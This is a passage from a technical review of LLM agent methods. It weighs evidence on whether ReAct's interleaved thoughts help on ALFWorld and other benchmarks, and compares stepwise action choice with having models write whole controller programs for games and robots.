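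Yao and colleagues argued that this "inner monologue" was mostly feedback from the environment and involved little thinking. To test whether free reasoning adds anything, they rewrote the thoughts in their own ALFWorld exemplars, limiting them to breaking down the current goal and naming the current subgoal. This excluded thoughts about whether a subgoal was complete, which subgoal came next, or where everyday knowledge suggested an object might be. This version scored 53% with its best prompt, against 71% for ReAct.

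Both versions received the same kind of observations from the game and wrote text between actions, so neither feedback alone nor extra text in the context can explain the 18-point gap. The gap suggests that the content of the thoughts matters, though the two versions also differed in how often they wrote them. The restricted exemplars repeated a thought before nearly every action, while ReAct's exemplars included thoughts only sparsely. If the 49-turn limit in the GPT-3 code also applied to PaLM, the restricted version had fewer turns left for acting.

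In the knife game, the restricted version went wrong in its first thought, when it planned to find a clean knife and put it on a countertop but left out the cleaning. The model then put a dirty knife on the countertop and kept repeating the same command. Across all six task types, though, restricted thoughts still worked better than no thoughts, and on cleaning tasks they had a higher success rate than ReAct's (68% versus 58%).

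The experiment does not test Inner Monologue itself, because PaLM wrote the restricted thoughts here, while object detectors and other separate components supplied the feedback in the original system. A robot with a reliable detector for finished steps might not need the model to note in a thought that a step is complete.

### Factual questions and loops

The results on factual questions were much less favourable. HotpotQA questions require information from at least two Wikipedia articles. In FEVER, the model must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it, or contains too little information to tell. The model could search for an article and read its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer. The prompts had six examples for HotpotQA and three for FEVER.

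| Method | HotpotQA, exact answers | FEVER, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| CoT | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| CoT, majority of 21 answers | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Act-only prompting | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, with CoT majority as a fallback | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| CoT majority, with ReAct as a fallback | 34.2% | 64.6% |

On HotpotQA, ReAct scored lower than both CoT and the plain prompt, which involved neither reasoning nor searching. On FEVER it beat both. Yao and colleagues explain that true and false claims in FEVER may differ only slightly, so checking the facts matters more. Adding thoughts to act-only prompting raised scores by about two points on each of these two benchmarks, far less than on ALFWorld or WebShop.

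To see why ReAct and CoT failed on HotpotQA, the researchers read 50 correct and 50 incorrect attempts from each method. Searching removed one source of error, invented facts or reasoning, which accounted for 56% of CoT's failures and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16% for CoT. One common error was to repeat earlier thoughts and actions without making progress. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful, from which the model often failed to recover.

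These loops also matter for the knife example because they show that writing thoughts does not reliably prevent a model from repeating itself. Once a thought and a failed action are in the context, the model can copy the pattern. Yao and colleagues suspected that always choosing the most likely token was partly responsible, but left other ways of choosing tokens for later work.

Combining CoT and ReAct gave the best results. In one combination, the model fell back on CoT if ReAct had not answered within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. In the other, it wrote 21 CoT answers and switched to ReAct if fewer than half agreed, which was taken as a sign that it lacked the facts and needed to look them up.

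### Smaller models

Yao and colleagues also tested two smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, on HotpotQA. With both, ReAct did worse than the other three prompts (plain, CoT and act-only). The researchers thought these models had difficulty learning both reasoning and acting from a few examples.

Further training on 3,000 attempts that had reached correct answers reversed the order, making ReAct the best of the four methods. With ReAct, the trained 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the trained 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on PaLM-540B. Small models could therefore learn the format through training, even though examples in the prompt had not been enough.

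The researchers also ran ReAct on a version of GPT-3, which solved 78.4% of the ALFWorld games with the prompts that had worked best for PaLM. According to the code repository, *ReAct Prompting*, GPT-3 scored lower than PaLM on WebShop (35.8% against 40%) and FEVER (54% against 62.2%). These runs show that ReAct could work with another model, but they had no act-only baseline, so they do not measure the effect of the thoughts.

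More recent small models can benefit from a ReAct prompt without further training. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) cites scores from earlier work in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 14.8% of ALFWorld tasks with a plain prompt and 31.2% with ReAct. A 1.5-billion-parameter version went from 4.1% to 12.8%. ALFWorld and HotpotQA make different demands, so these results don't directly contradict the PaLM ones. Training still makes a much larger difference than the prompt. In *Agent-G²* (2026), the same 7-billion-parameter model reached 98.4% on ALFWorld after reinforcement learning.

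## The case that the examples in the prompt do most of the work

In Yao and colleagues' ALFWorld prompts, the examples always came from the same task type as the new game. If the agent had to clean a knife, both examples showed an agent cleaning something. A model that does well with these prompts might be reasoning about the new game, but it might also be copying the examples and changing the names of the objects.

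Mudit Verma, Siddhant Bhambri and Subbarao Kambhampati argue that copying from the examples in the prompt explains most of ReAct's success. They first argued this in a 2024 paper, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, using four models on ALFWorld. In the 2025 journal version, Bhambri et al. add more models, tests on WebShop and an act-only baseline.

"On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models" considers three possible sources of ReAct's success: where the thoughts appear, what they contain, and how closely the exemplars resemble the new task. Its experiments vary one of these at a time and keep the rest of Yao and colleagues' code. If scores hold up when the thoughts are moved or emptied of content, but collapse when the exemplars come from another task type, then ReAct's success must come mostly from the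 resemblance. ReAct would also be less useful than it looks, because somebody would have to write new exemplars for every kind of task.

### The changes to the exemplars

In one of the original exemplars, an agent has to find an apple and put it on a side table. It lists likely places in a thought, searches them, sees the apple in the bin, and notes in another thought what to do next. The researchers made these changes, among others:

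| Change | What the apple exemplar then contains |
|---|---|
| Thoughts at the start | One opening thought with the whole plan, and none later |
| Generic thoughts at the start | The same plan, but with "the object" and "the desired location" instead of names |
| Placebo thoughts | "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" in place of every thought |
| Reversed thoughts | The same sentences in the opposite order, so that taking the apple comes before finding it |
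| Failures | Two commands that don't work, such as putting the apple down before picking it up |
| Explained failures | The same two commands, each followed by a thought that gives the reason |
| Synonyms | "Refrigerator" for "fridge", "nightstand" for "sidetable" and so on, while the new game keeps the old names |
| Shortest route | An agent that goes straight to the bin, with no search |
| Another task type | A different task, such as examining an object under a lamp |

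The researchers call the version with thoughts at the start "CoT", meaning a plan followed by actions and observations. The agent doesn't yet know where the apple is, so the plan has to leave some things open, and "Now I find" becomes "Once I find".

### Moving and replacing the thoughts

These are the success rates in the journal version, in percent:

| Model | Games | No thoughts (act-only) | ReAct | Thoughts at the start | Placebo | Reversed | Failures |
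|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 134 | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 28.3 | 43.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 134 | 44 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 42.5 | 47 |
| GPT-4-0314 | 60 | not run | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 30 | 50 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 60 | 70 | 26.7 | 40 | 36.6 | 30 | 60 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 53.3 |

Moving the thoughts to the start raised the scores of all four OpenAI models by 11 to 20 points. Opus did slightly worse, by four games out of 60. On this evidence, alternating thoughts with actions does not improve performance on ALFWorld.

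One published game suggests how thoughts between actions can do harm. The model had to put a pencil on a shelf. With ReAct, it found the pencil, went to shelf 1, and wrote that because this shelf was empty it needed to find another. It then rejected shelf 2 because there was a mug on it. After more thoughts of this kind, it failed. With the plan at the start, the model had no opportunity to invent these conditions, and it succeeded.

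The number of turns may also account for part of the gain. Thoughts count towards the 49-turn limit in Yao's code, so a single opening thought leaves more turns for acting.

The effect of replacing real thoughts with placebo ones varied by model. It made little difference to GPT-3.5-Turbo and improved the scores of both versions of GPT-4. But it cut Opus's score from 56.6% to 30%, the largest fall for any change to the thoughts, and GPT-3.5-Instruct lost almost ten points. These results are less clear than the researchers' summary that placebo thoughts work about as well as real ones.

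The generic plan differs from the specific plan only in its wording, so it is a cleaner test of content. All five models did 3 to 13 points worse with it. Naming the apple and the side table in the exemplar's plan therefore seems to help, perhaps because the model then names the right object in its own plan.

Reversing the sentences in the thoughts made little difference to most models, and the researchers take this as a sign that the models don't use the thoughts. But a reversed thought contains the same information as the original, so a model that did use its thoughts might also be unaffected.

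Bhambri et al. also report that an invalid command followed 40% of GPT-3.5-Instruct's thoughts and about 80% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. These figures suggest that the models often failed to act on their thoughts, but they would be easier to interpret alongside the rate of invalid commands that did not follow a thought.

### Removing the thoughts altogether

The 2024 version had no act-only baseline, so its experiments could compare kinds of thought but not test whether thoughts helped at all. A model with placebo thoughts might match ReAct because thoughts are useless, or because a pause before acting helps with both prompts.

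One set of runs came close. A diagram in the paper shows a thought in the exemplar with failures, but the full prompt in the appendix contains no thoughts. The researchers note that models don't write thoughts when the exemplars lack them, so these runs were probably act-only with two failed commands added. They beat ReAct on three of the five models and came within four points of it on the other two. Adding thoughts that explained the failures lowered every model's score, and Opus fell from 53.3% to 30%.

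The journal version adds the missing baseline, Act-only prompting. Act-only prompting beat ReAct by 43 points on GPT-4-0613 and by 7 on GPT-3.5-Turbo, but ReAct won by 13 points on Opus and by 7 on GPT-3.5-Instruct. The 26-point gain from thoughts on PaLM, in Yao and colleagues' best runs, therefore does not carry over to every model.

Comparison with the same baseline also suggests that thoughts contribute something. Three of the four models with an act-only score did better with thoughts at the start than with no thoughts, by 7, 12 and 18 points. The exception, GPT-4-0613, scored 70% without thoughts and 40% with thoughts at the start. All four models did worse with placebo thoughts than with no thoughts, so the placebo is not a neutral substitute for an empty thought.

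### Changing the exemplars' task

The largest effects came from changes to the exemplars' tasks and vocabulary (success rates in percent):

| Model | ReAct | Synonyms | Shortest route | One exemplar from another type | Both from another type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 1.6 | 20.1 | 28.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 50.7 | 47.6 | 39.5 | 17.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4-0314 | 23.3 | 13.3 | 50 | 16.6 | 0 |
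| GPT-4-0613 | 26.7 | 10 | 53.3 | 20 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 50 | 43.3 | 60 | 6.6 |

The strongest evidence for the researchers' position is that every model fell below 7% when both exemplars came from another task type. By their count, up to 80% of the actions are the same across task types, so an agent that understood the exemplars should have been able to reuse most of what they contained.

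Mismatching only one of the two exemplars was much less harmful. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Opus did no worse, although the researchers write that performance drops significantly in this case. GPT-3.5-Instruct lost 33 points. The second exemplar still matched the new game and came right before it, so one good match may be enough for some models. Most models also stayed close to their ReAct scores when the prompt had six exemplars, one for each task type, although this prompt was too long for GPT-3.5-Instruct.

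The collapse with two mismatched exemplars has a simpler possible cause than a failure to reason. The prompt contains no list of commands. It opens with one sentence about interacting with a household, followed by the exemplars and the new task, so the exemplars are the model's only source for the exact form of each command. The researchers paired the task types arbitrarily, and most of the pairings left out a command that the new game required:

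| New game | Exemplars | Needed command that the exemplars' tasks do not use |
|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | Examine under a lamp | `put … in/on …` |
| Clean, then put | Cool, then put | `clean … with …` |
| Heat, then put | Put an object somewhere | `heat … with …` |
| Cool, then put | Put two objects somewhere | `cool … with …` |
| Examine under a lamp | Clean, then put | `use …` |
| Put two objects somewhere | Heat, then put | None |

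A model that has seen only lamp tasks would have to guess that the game requires "in/on", with the slash. The task types share 80% of their actions, but that doesn't help much if the remaining 20% includes the command that finishes the game.

Missing commands can't explain all the failures, though. In a separate test, GPT-3.5-Instruct saw exemplars of an agent putting down one object, then had to put down two. The exemplars contained every command it needed, and it only had to do the same thing twice, but its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. When it had to put down one object after exemplars about heating, which also include putting, its success rate fell from 18% to 0%. GPT-4-0314 failed all ten of its two-object games after exemplars about heating. These results are better evidence of a failure to transfer, but they come from old models and a small number of games.

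The synonym test has a more serious problem. The published prompt contains the command "oballpointpen refrigerator 1", apparently because an automatic replacement changed the "pen" in "open". "Potato" became "saucepanato" in the same way. A model that copied the corrupted command would fail to open anything, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's fall to 1.6% may reflect that error rather than sensitivity to synonyms. GPT-3.5-Instruct lost only three points with the same change, and Opus lost four games out of 60, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of a severe effect on Opus.

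Removing the search from the exemplars roughly doubled the scores of both versions of GPT-4 but lowered those of the other three models by 7 to 13 points. The exemplars evidently influence how a model searches as well as which commands it uses, but showing a thorough search doesn't always improve the score.

Mismatched exemplars also hurt performance when the prompt puts the thoughts at the start, so ReAct is not the only method that depends on similar exemplars. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell from 46.6% to 28.3% with one mismatched exemplar and to 10.4% with two.

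### How firm the numbers are

To save money, the researchers ran GPT-4 and Opus on only ten games of each type, 60 in total. With that many games, the 95% confidence interval around a score near 50% extends about 13 points either side. The journal version gives about 10 points for every model regardless of the number of games, which would be right for 100 games. The 20-point gain for GPT-4-0314 and the 27-point loss for Opus with the placebo are probably real. Most of the differences below ten points on these models could be due to chance.

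Even the main result for GPT-3.5-Turbo is a little uncertain. Its 46.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of games out of 134, but it does match 28 out of 60, so that run may have used the smaller set while the ReAct baseline used the full one. The figure could also be an average over the six task types. The 19-point gain is too large for either possibility to account for it.

One baseline changed between the 2024 version and the journal version. GPT-3.5-Instruct's ReAct score rose from 44.7% to 50.7%, while its scores with altered exemplars stayed the same. As a result, exemplars with explained failures went from matching ReAct to scoring six points below it, and exemplars with synonyms went from a small gain to a small loss. The journal text still describes failures in the exemplars as improving the GPT models, which is no longer true of GPT-3.5-Instruct. The journal version also lists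 under GPT-4-0314 the scores that the 2024 version listed under GPT-4-0613.

Some models never got far enough to test the theory. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B scored zero on ALFWorld with every prompt. GPT-4o put justifications in front of its commands, and the game could not read them. The Claude models also scored zero at first. An added instruction to give one action at a time and nothing else helped Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet, but not the smaller Haiku. When the researchers added the same instruction to GPT-3.5-Turbo's prompt, its score dropped to 1%. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* reports a similar problem in 2026:

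Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1 kept producing malformed commands under ReAct, and the researchers listed their ReAct scores as unavailable. Missing scores like these reflect a mismatch between a model's output format and the game's parser, not the value of the thoughts ReAct has the model write.

### WebShop

The WebShop results add little, because nearly every attempt failed and the test therefore can't distinguish between prompts. No model scored above 9% with any prompt, whereas PaLM had reached 40% with ReAct. GPT-3.5-Instruct scored 7.24% without thoughts, 7.16% with ReAct and 7.52% with thoughts at the start. On GPT-4-0613, act-only prompting beat ReAct by 8% to 4%, or four purchases to two out of 50 attempts.

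Bhambri et al. suggest that scores fell because they drew shopping requests at random, and these may have resembled the example less than the original requests did. But Yao et al. used a single example for 500 different requests, so it can't have closely resembled most of them. A difference in output format, like the one that made GPT-4o fail on ALFWorld, could also produce scores this low.

### The claim that ReAct is robust

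Yao and colleagues had claimed the opposite, describing ReAct's performance as "robust to prompt selections". They also wrote that they had not specially selected exemplars or designed thoughts. But all six pairs of exemplars they tested matched the type of task being attempted, so the objects and rooms varied but the task type did not. Both claims can be true, because ReAct kept its lead over act-only prompting when the exemplars changed within a task type, but its success rate collapsed when they came from another type.

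The similarity of the exemplars also can't explain PaLM's gain, because both prompts used the same solved games and so resembled the new game equally. Similar exemplars may be necessary for a high score, and thoughts may still raise it. Explaining the gain without crediting the thoughts would require some other difference between the prompts.

Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *ReflAct*, provide a useful independent check. They ran four models on all 134 ALFWorld games with no thoughts, with ReAct, and with a single plan before the first action:

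| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | Plan at the start only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 85.1% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 53.0% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.7% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6% | 29.1% | 30.6% |

A plan at the start did at least as well as ReAct on every model, which supports the argument that ALFWorld doesn't require thoughts between actions. But ReAct also beat act-only prompting on every model, by 7 to 28 points. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, which had scored zero in the earlier study, produced usable commands here.

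Kim and colleagues also tested directly whether a thought affects the next action. In one game, Llama-3.1-8B had to heat an apple and had just opened the microwave. The researchers inserted different thoughts at that point and measured the probability of each possible command. A relevant thought made the right command more likely, and false or conflicting thoughts made wrong commands more likely. Over all 134 games, the average entropy of the model's choice fell from 1.23 without thoughts to 0.30 with ReAct, which means the probability was much more concentrated on particular commands, whether or not they were right. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that models' thoughts don't affect their actions.

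Success rates also rose when the instruction was to reflect on the agent's state in relation to the goal instead of on the next action. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 29.1% to 60.5%, and GPT-4o's from 85.1% to 93.3%. The exemplars were rewritten to contain matching reflections, so these gains combine the effects of the new instruction and the new exemplars.

ALFWorld limits what these studies can establish. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) shows that an agent given a list of the currently valid actions could play perfectly without reading any other observations. Yao and colleagues' prompts include no such list, so the models in the exemplar tests could not use this shortcut. But in set-ups that include the list, a high ALFWorld score is weak evidence that an agent reasons about what it observes.

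### Choosing exemplars for control code

None of these experiments involved writing a program, so any conclusions about control code are inferences. The results apply most directly to stepwise ReAct, where the model calls one primitive at each step.

Exemplars often serve as documentation, and they were the only documentation in the ALFWorld prompts. A prompt for a robot should list every primitive with its arguments and return values, so that the model doesn't have to guess how to write a call that the exemplars omit. Names in the exemplars should match the real ones exactly. Anyone who renames primitives automatically should read the resulting prompt, given what happened to "open".

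The exemplars should then cover the structure of the new task as well as its vocabulary. If the robot has to carry every cup to the sink, an exemplar in which it carries one book uses all the right primitives but contains no repetition. GPT-3.5-Instruct failed most of its games when its exemplars had this kind of gap. A better exemplar would have the robot move several objects and deal with a failed grasp. A model writing a program might only need to add a loop around code it has already seen, which could be easier, but these studies did not test that.

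If a robot has many kinds of task, a prompt can include one example of each, with the one closest to the current task last. Last worked best of the three positions tested with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Another option is to store solved tasks and retrieve relevant ones for each new prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) tests this with 1,805 expert runs of ALFWorld's harder tasks, and includes a control whose store contains only runs of easier ones.

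Such a control would also be valuable when comparing prompts for control code. If a new method's examples were written for the test tasks and the ReAct baseline's examples came from elsewhere, the difference in scores partly reflects the examples. Giving both methods the same examples removes that advantage, and testing them on a task type that no example covers would show how much each method depends on a close match.

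## The case for writing a whole controller instead of choosing each action

Better exemplars can improve each choice a model makes under stepwise ReAct, but they don't reduce the number of choices. In the kitchen example, carrying twenty cups to the sink would take about 45 model calls, while writing a controller with a loop would take one. Researchers who favour whole controllers want the model to reason before the robot starts or between runs, and the program to choose each action.

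Writing a whole controller takes fewer model calls than choosing each action, which saves time and money. It may also reduce mistakes, because each separately chosen action is another chance to go wrong, while a program's loop only has to be written correctly once for the computer to repeat it exactly. The computer will also repeat any error in the loop, so the argument depends on how often the model writes a good one.

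### Loops, variables and combined calls

Liang and colleagues made an early version of this case in 2022, using Codex to turn commands in everyday language into robot programs. One command was to move a red block to the right, 5 cm at a time, while it was left of a blue bowl. Codex wrote a `while` loop that compared the two positions before each move, although the prompt contained no example of such a loop. If the model had chosen each action instead, it would have had to make that comparison itself before every move.

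A program can use variables to calculate a movement. A planner that writes in English can produce the step "move a bit right", but the robot can carry it out only if somebody has already built that skill. Codex wrote code that read the gripper's position, added a small distance to one coordinate and moved there. Codex could also call functions that did not exist yet, and further model calls then wrote them. Liang and colleagues describe this as a variant of CoT, since the names of the missing functions outline the solution. Writing code this way raised the larger Codex model's score from 81% to 95% on 37 programming problems with a robotics theme.

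In a simulated tabletop task, the programs in "Code as Policies" did better than a language-model planner that used English. On multi-step instructions of a familiar kind, the programs succeeded 97% of the time and the planner 86%. On new kinds of instruction, the rates were 80% and 64%. ReAct appeared a month after the paper, so these results don't compare code with stepwise reasoning.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* that such robot programs struggle to adjust to new observations. In their method, CodeAct, each action is a piece of Python code, and the model receives its output before writing the next piece. A single action can call several tools, store their results and loop over many inputs.

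"Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents" compared models calling tools through Python code, text commands and JSON, a structured data format. It used 82 tasks, such as planning a trip, that usually require several tools. Within a limit of ten turns, one version of GPT-4 solved 74.4% with code, 53.7% with text commands and 52.4% with JSON. It also needed about two fewer turns with code. Code was the best or joint best format for 12 of the 17 models, but for only 8 when a task needed a single tool call, where loops and variables could not help. The advantage therefore seems to come mainly from combining calls, not just from models' familiarity with Python.

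CodeAct still returns observations to the model after every piece of code. It supports the claim that an action should be a program, which is weaker than the claim that one program should do the whole task.

### Code to Control

Ahmed and colleagues test the stronger claim on Atari games. Software first converts each frame into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and velocities. The prompt contains this list and the available actions, but not the rules of the game or any demonstration. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a Python function that takes the current objects and returns an action. The game runs that function at every time step.

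The model then revises the program after each of 20 episodes, using the score and a record of the play. Each revision starts from the latest program, even if it played badly, but the system keeps a copy of the best one so far.

One revision in Pong shows how the loop can work. An early program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height, so the paddle kept arriving late. After seeing the record, the model changed two lines, which look like this in simplified form:

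```python
# Before: score -8
target = ball.y
tolerance = 8

# After: score +18
target = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy
tolerance = 4
```

The new target is where the ball will be five time steps later, and the smaller tolerance keeps the paddle closer to it. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so scores range from −21 to +21.

In 72% of the 360 Atari episodes, the revised program scored below the best earlier episode in the same run, and the best program typically appeared around the fifth episode. No program crashed or returned an invalid action. The bad revisions replaced working rules with worse ones, which is why keeping a copy of the best program matters.

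| Method | Pong score | How it chooses an action | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code to Control | +18 | Runs the finished program | 11.4 microseconds |
| ReAct | −17 | Calls the language model | 1.29 seconds |
| WorldCoder | −19 | Plans with a program that predicts the game | 46 milliseconds |

Choosing an action with ReAct took about 113,000 times as long as with the program written by Code to Control. Code to Control also beat ReAct and WorldCoder on the five games other than Pong (Breakout, Freeway, Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby). It did better than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on three of the six games, even after PPO had trained for 20 million steps. The Pong program needed about 25,000 steps.

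The method differs for simulated walking robots because each joint needs a numerical command rather than an action chosen from a list. The model writes formulas for quantities such as body tilt and forward speed, and a random search finds the weights that convert these quantities into joint commands. The resulting controllers beat two planning methods on nine of ten tasks, but Ahmed and colleagues did not test ReAct on these tasks.

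### Whether ReAct is a fair opponent in a fast game

A language model that takes 1.29 seconds to choose each action cannot play live Pong, because about 77 frames pass in that time at 60 frames per second. Emulators normally wait for the next action, though, so the delay alone probably does not explain the score of −17.

The budgets are harder to judge. Code to Control used 120 calls and 487,000 tokens for one run of each of the six games, while ReAct had a limit on tokens instead of calls. The figures for Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes, show how differently the two methods spend a budget:

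| | Code to Control | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 20 | 314 |
| Tokens | 96,000 | 44.5 million |
| Game steps | 21,419 | 356 |
| Score | 311, when the time limit ended the game | 5 |

ReAct used about 460 times as many tokens as writing a whole controller and produced one sixtieth as much gameplay. It averaged roughly 142,000 tokens per call, which suggests that each prompt repeated a long record of earlier steps. A shorter prompt with only the last few frames might have allowed many more actions for the same number of tokens.

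ReAct also had less opportunity to learn from complete games. The reported score is from the best episode in a run, and Code to Control had 20 episodes, with a revision after each. A closer comparison would let the ReAct agent play 20 whole games and write notes between them. Without that comparison, the Pong result is strong evidence that a program is cheaper and fast enough for live play, but weaker evidence that writing code leads to better decisions than reasoning at each step.

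The games also suit programs because the right move, in Pong for example, depends on a few numbers that the prompt supplies directly. Ahmed and colleagues limit their argument to tasks where a good action follows from the current observation, and suggest that planning methods may do better when the agent has to look far ahead.

### Programs that the model completes while they run

A program does not have to be complete before it starts. In ReCode, the method that Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce in *RECODE*, the model first writes an outline containing calls to functions that don't exist. For the cups, an outline might be:

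```python
cups = find_cups("kitchen")
clear_tops(cups)
move_to_sink(cups)
```

When execution reaches a missing function, the system calls the model to write it. The prompt includes the current variables, so the code for `clear_tops` can account for a plate that `find_cups` reported. The new code can contain further missing functions, up to ten levels deep. The prompt includes only the parts of the history that earlier code saved in variables.

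Yu and colleagues compared ReCode with ReAct and CodeAct on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory in text form. These are average rewards in percent, using the test sets of unfamiliar tasks for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld:

| Model | Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | ReAct | 64.2 | 38.9 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | CodeAct | 85.1 | 18.4 | 21.4 |
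| GPT-4o mini | ReCode | 96.3 | 41.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ReAct | 85.1 | 25.6 | 39.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CodeAct | 63.4 | 20.6 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ReCode | 96.3 | 43.8 | 46.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | ReAct | 88.1 | 61.8 | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | CodeAct | 59.7 | 27.9 | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | ReCode | 94.8 | 50.2 | 55.1 |

ReCode did best in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V3.1, where ReAct led by more than 11 points. With GPT-4o mini, ReCode cost about 0.2 cents per run, compared with 0.9 for ReAct and 1.2 for CodeAct.

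CodeAct beat ReAct in only three of the nine comparisons, which is evidence against any general claim that code is the better format. Wang and colleagues' work would suggest the opposite result. The difference may come from the tasks. Wang and colleagues chose problems where combining several tools helps, whereas an agent searching a house often has to see one result before it can choose the next action.

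Yu and colleagues also tested two tasks with a simulated robot arm, in which the model has to supply exact coordinates. Their whole-program baseline, based on Code as Policies, filled in all the missing functions before execution. Each figure is the success rate over 50 episodes:

| Model | Method | Pick up a cube | Pull a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | ReAct | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole program | 34% | 34% |
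| GPT-4o mini | ReCode | 78% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ReAct | 40% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Whole program | 82% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ReCode | 90% | 100% |

Whole programs beat ReAct in all four comparisons, by 14 to 42 points. ReCode beat whole programs, which suggests that it helps to leave some decisions until the program is running. But ReCode also has the model repair code that crashes, so the timing of those decisions may explain only part of its lead.

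### The gain from code and the gain from revision

A controller that a model has revised several times benefits both from being code and from feedback on earlier runs. *Code-Driven Planning in Grid Worlds with Large Language Models* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Tang and Kejriwal, 2025) reports results that partly separate these two benefits. In its method, Iterative Programmatic Planning, a model writes a program that takes a map of a grid and returns a list of actions. The researchers run the program on a set of training grids, show the model the three worst results, and ask for a revision. They repeat this until the average score stops improving.

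For o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, they also report CoT prompts that ask for the actions directly, with a new model call for each grid. In the two-step version, the model writes half the plan, sees the updated grid, and writes the rest. The tasks come from MiniGrid, a set of small puzzles with doors and keys, and the highest possible reward is 1:

| Task | CoT plan | Two-step CoT plan | First program | Revised program |
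|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Find a key and go through a door | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Fetch a box from behind a locked door | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

The first program scored lower than the CoT plan on every task, so writing code was a disadvantage for this model until revision made up for it. A first draft of a program is harder to write than a plan because the program has to work on every grid, not just one. The CoT prompts never included feedback on failed attempts, and an equal number of revisions might have improved their results. Even without that feedback, showing the model the updated grid once let two-step CoT match or nearly match the revised program on the first two tasks and score slightly higher on the third.

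In the other benchmark, GRASP, an agent has 20 steps to collect energy on a grid. On one version, revision raised Claude 3.7's average score from 1.32 to 2.82 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from −0.48 to 3.27, but lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 1.96 to 1.65. That drop may be partly due to the published procedure, which stops when a revision fails to improve the score and returns that revision. Code to Control would have returned the best earlier program instead.

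The published GRASP scores don't show how revision changed o3-mini's performance, because all ten of its first-draft scores are identical to the revised scores of another model, o1. This looks like a copying error.

The model has to write and revise the program only once, and the program then runs without it. With o3-mini, this cost about 8 cents per task, while a CoT plan cost about 0.2 cents per grid. At those prices, the program becomes cheaper after 40 grids. But these grids are fully visible and each action has a predictable result, so the program never has to deal with a surprise like the plate.

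### Code and tool calls over the same primitives

Si, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, ran a larger and better controlled comparison with robots. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as two agents with the same primitives, on the same 700 simulated task instances. One agent called the primitives as tools, usually seeing each result before its next call. The other wrote short Python programs that could call several primitives, check the results and retry before returning anything to the model.

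| Tasks | Tool calls | Code |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO (altered layouts, objects and goals) | 83.0% | 94.0% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 (two arms) | 60.0% | 69.2% |
| RoboCasa365, single skills | 78.9% | 86.7% |
| RoboCasa365, combined skills | 34.4% | 39.4% |
| All 700 instances | 63.1% | 71.7% |

On instances that both the tool-calling agent and the code-writing agent solved, writing code cut the average number of model calls from 17.0 to 8.7 and input tokens from 788,000 to 276,000. In one episode, a single program calculated where to put a bowl, lowered it, released it and checked whether the task was finished. The tool-calling agent used four model calls for the same stage.

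Each agent could make at most 40 model calls, or 100 on the combined tasks, and this limit favours code because one call can contain many actions. Code solved 96 instances that tool calling did not, and in 52 of them the tool-calling agent had run out of calls. If it had solved all 52 with more calls, it would have reached 70.6%, almost level with code. That is an upper bound, since some of those episodes would surely have failed anyway, but much of code's 8.6-point gain could come from needing fewer calls rather than making better decisions.

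Code probably also helped with some decisions. In one instance, both agents dropped a coffee pot. The agent with code calculated the pot's tilt from points on its lid, which none of the primitives did, then turned the pot upright and set it on the burner.

The size of the gain also depended on the rest of the prompt. Si and colleagues repeated the two-arm tasks without the learned movement skills that had been among the primitives, and code scored 68.8% to tool calling's 42.8%. When they also removed the written operating guides, tool calling improved to 60.4% and code fell slightly to 66.4%. The gap shrank from 26 points to 6, apparently because the guides had been hurting tool calling.

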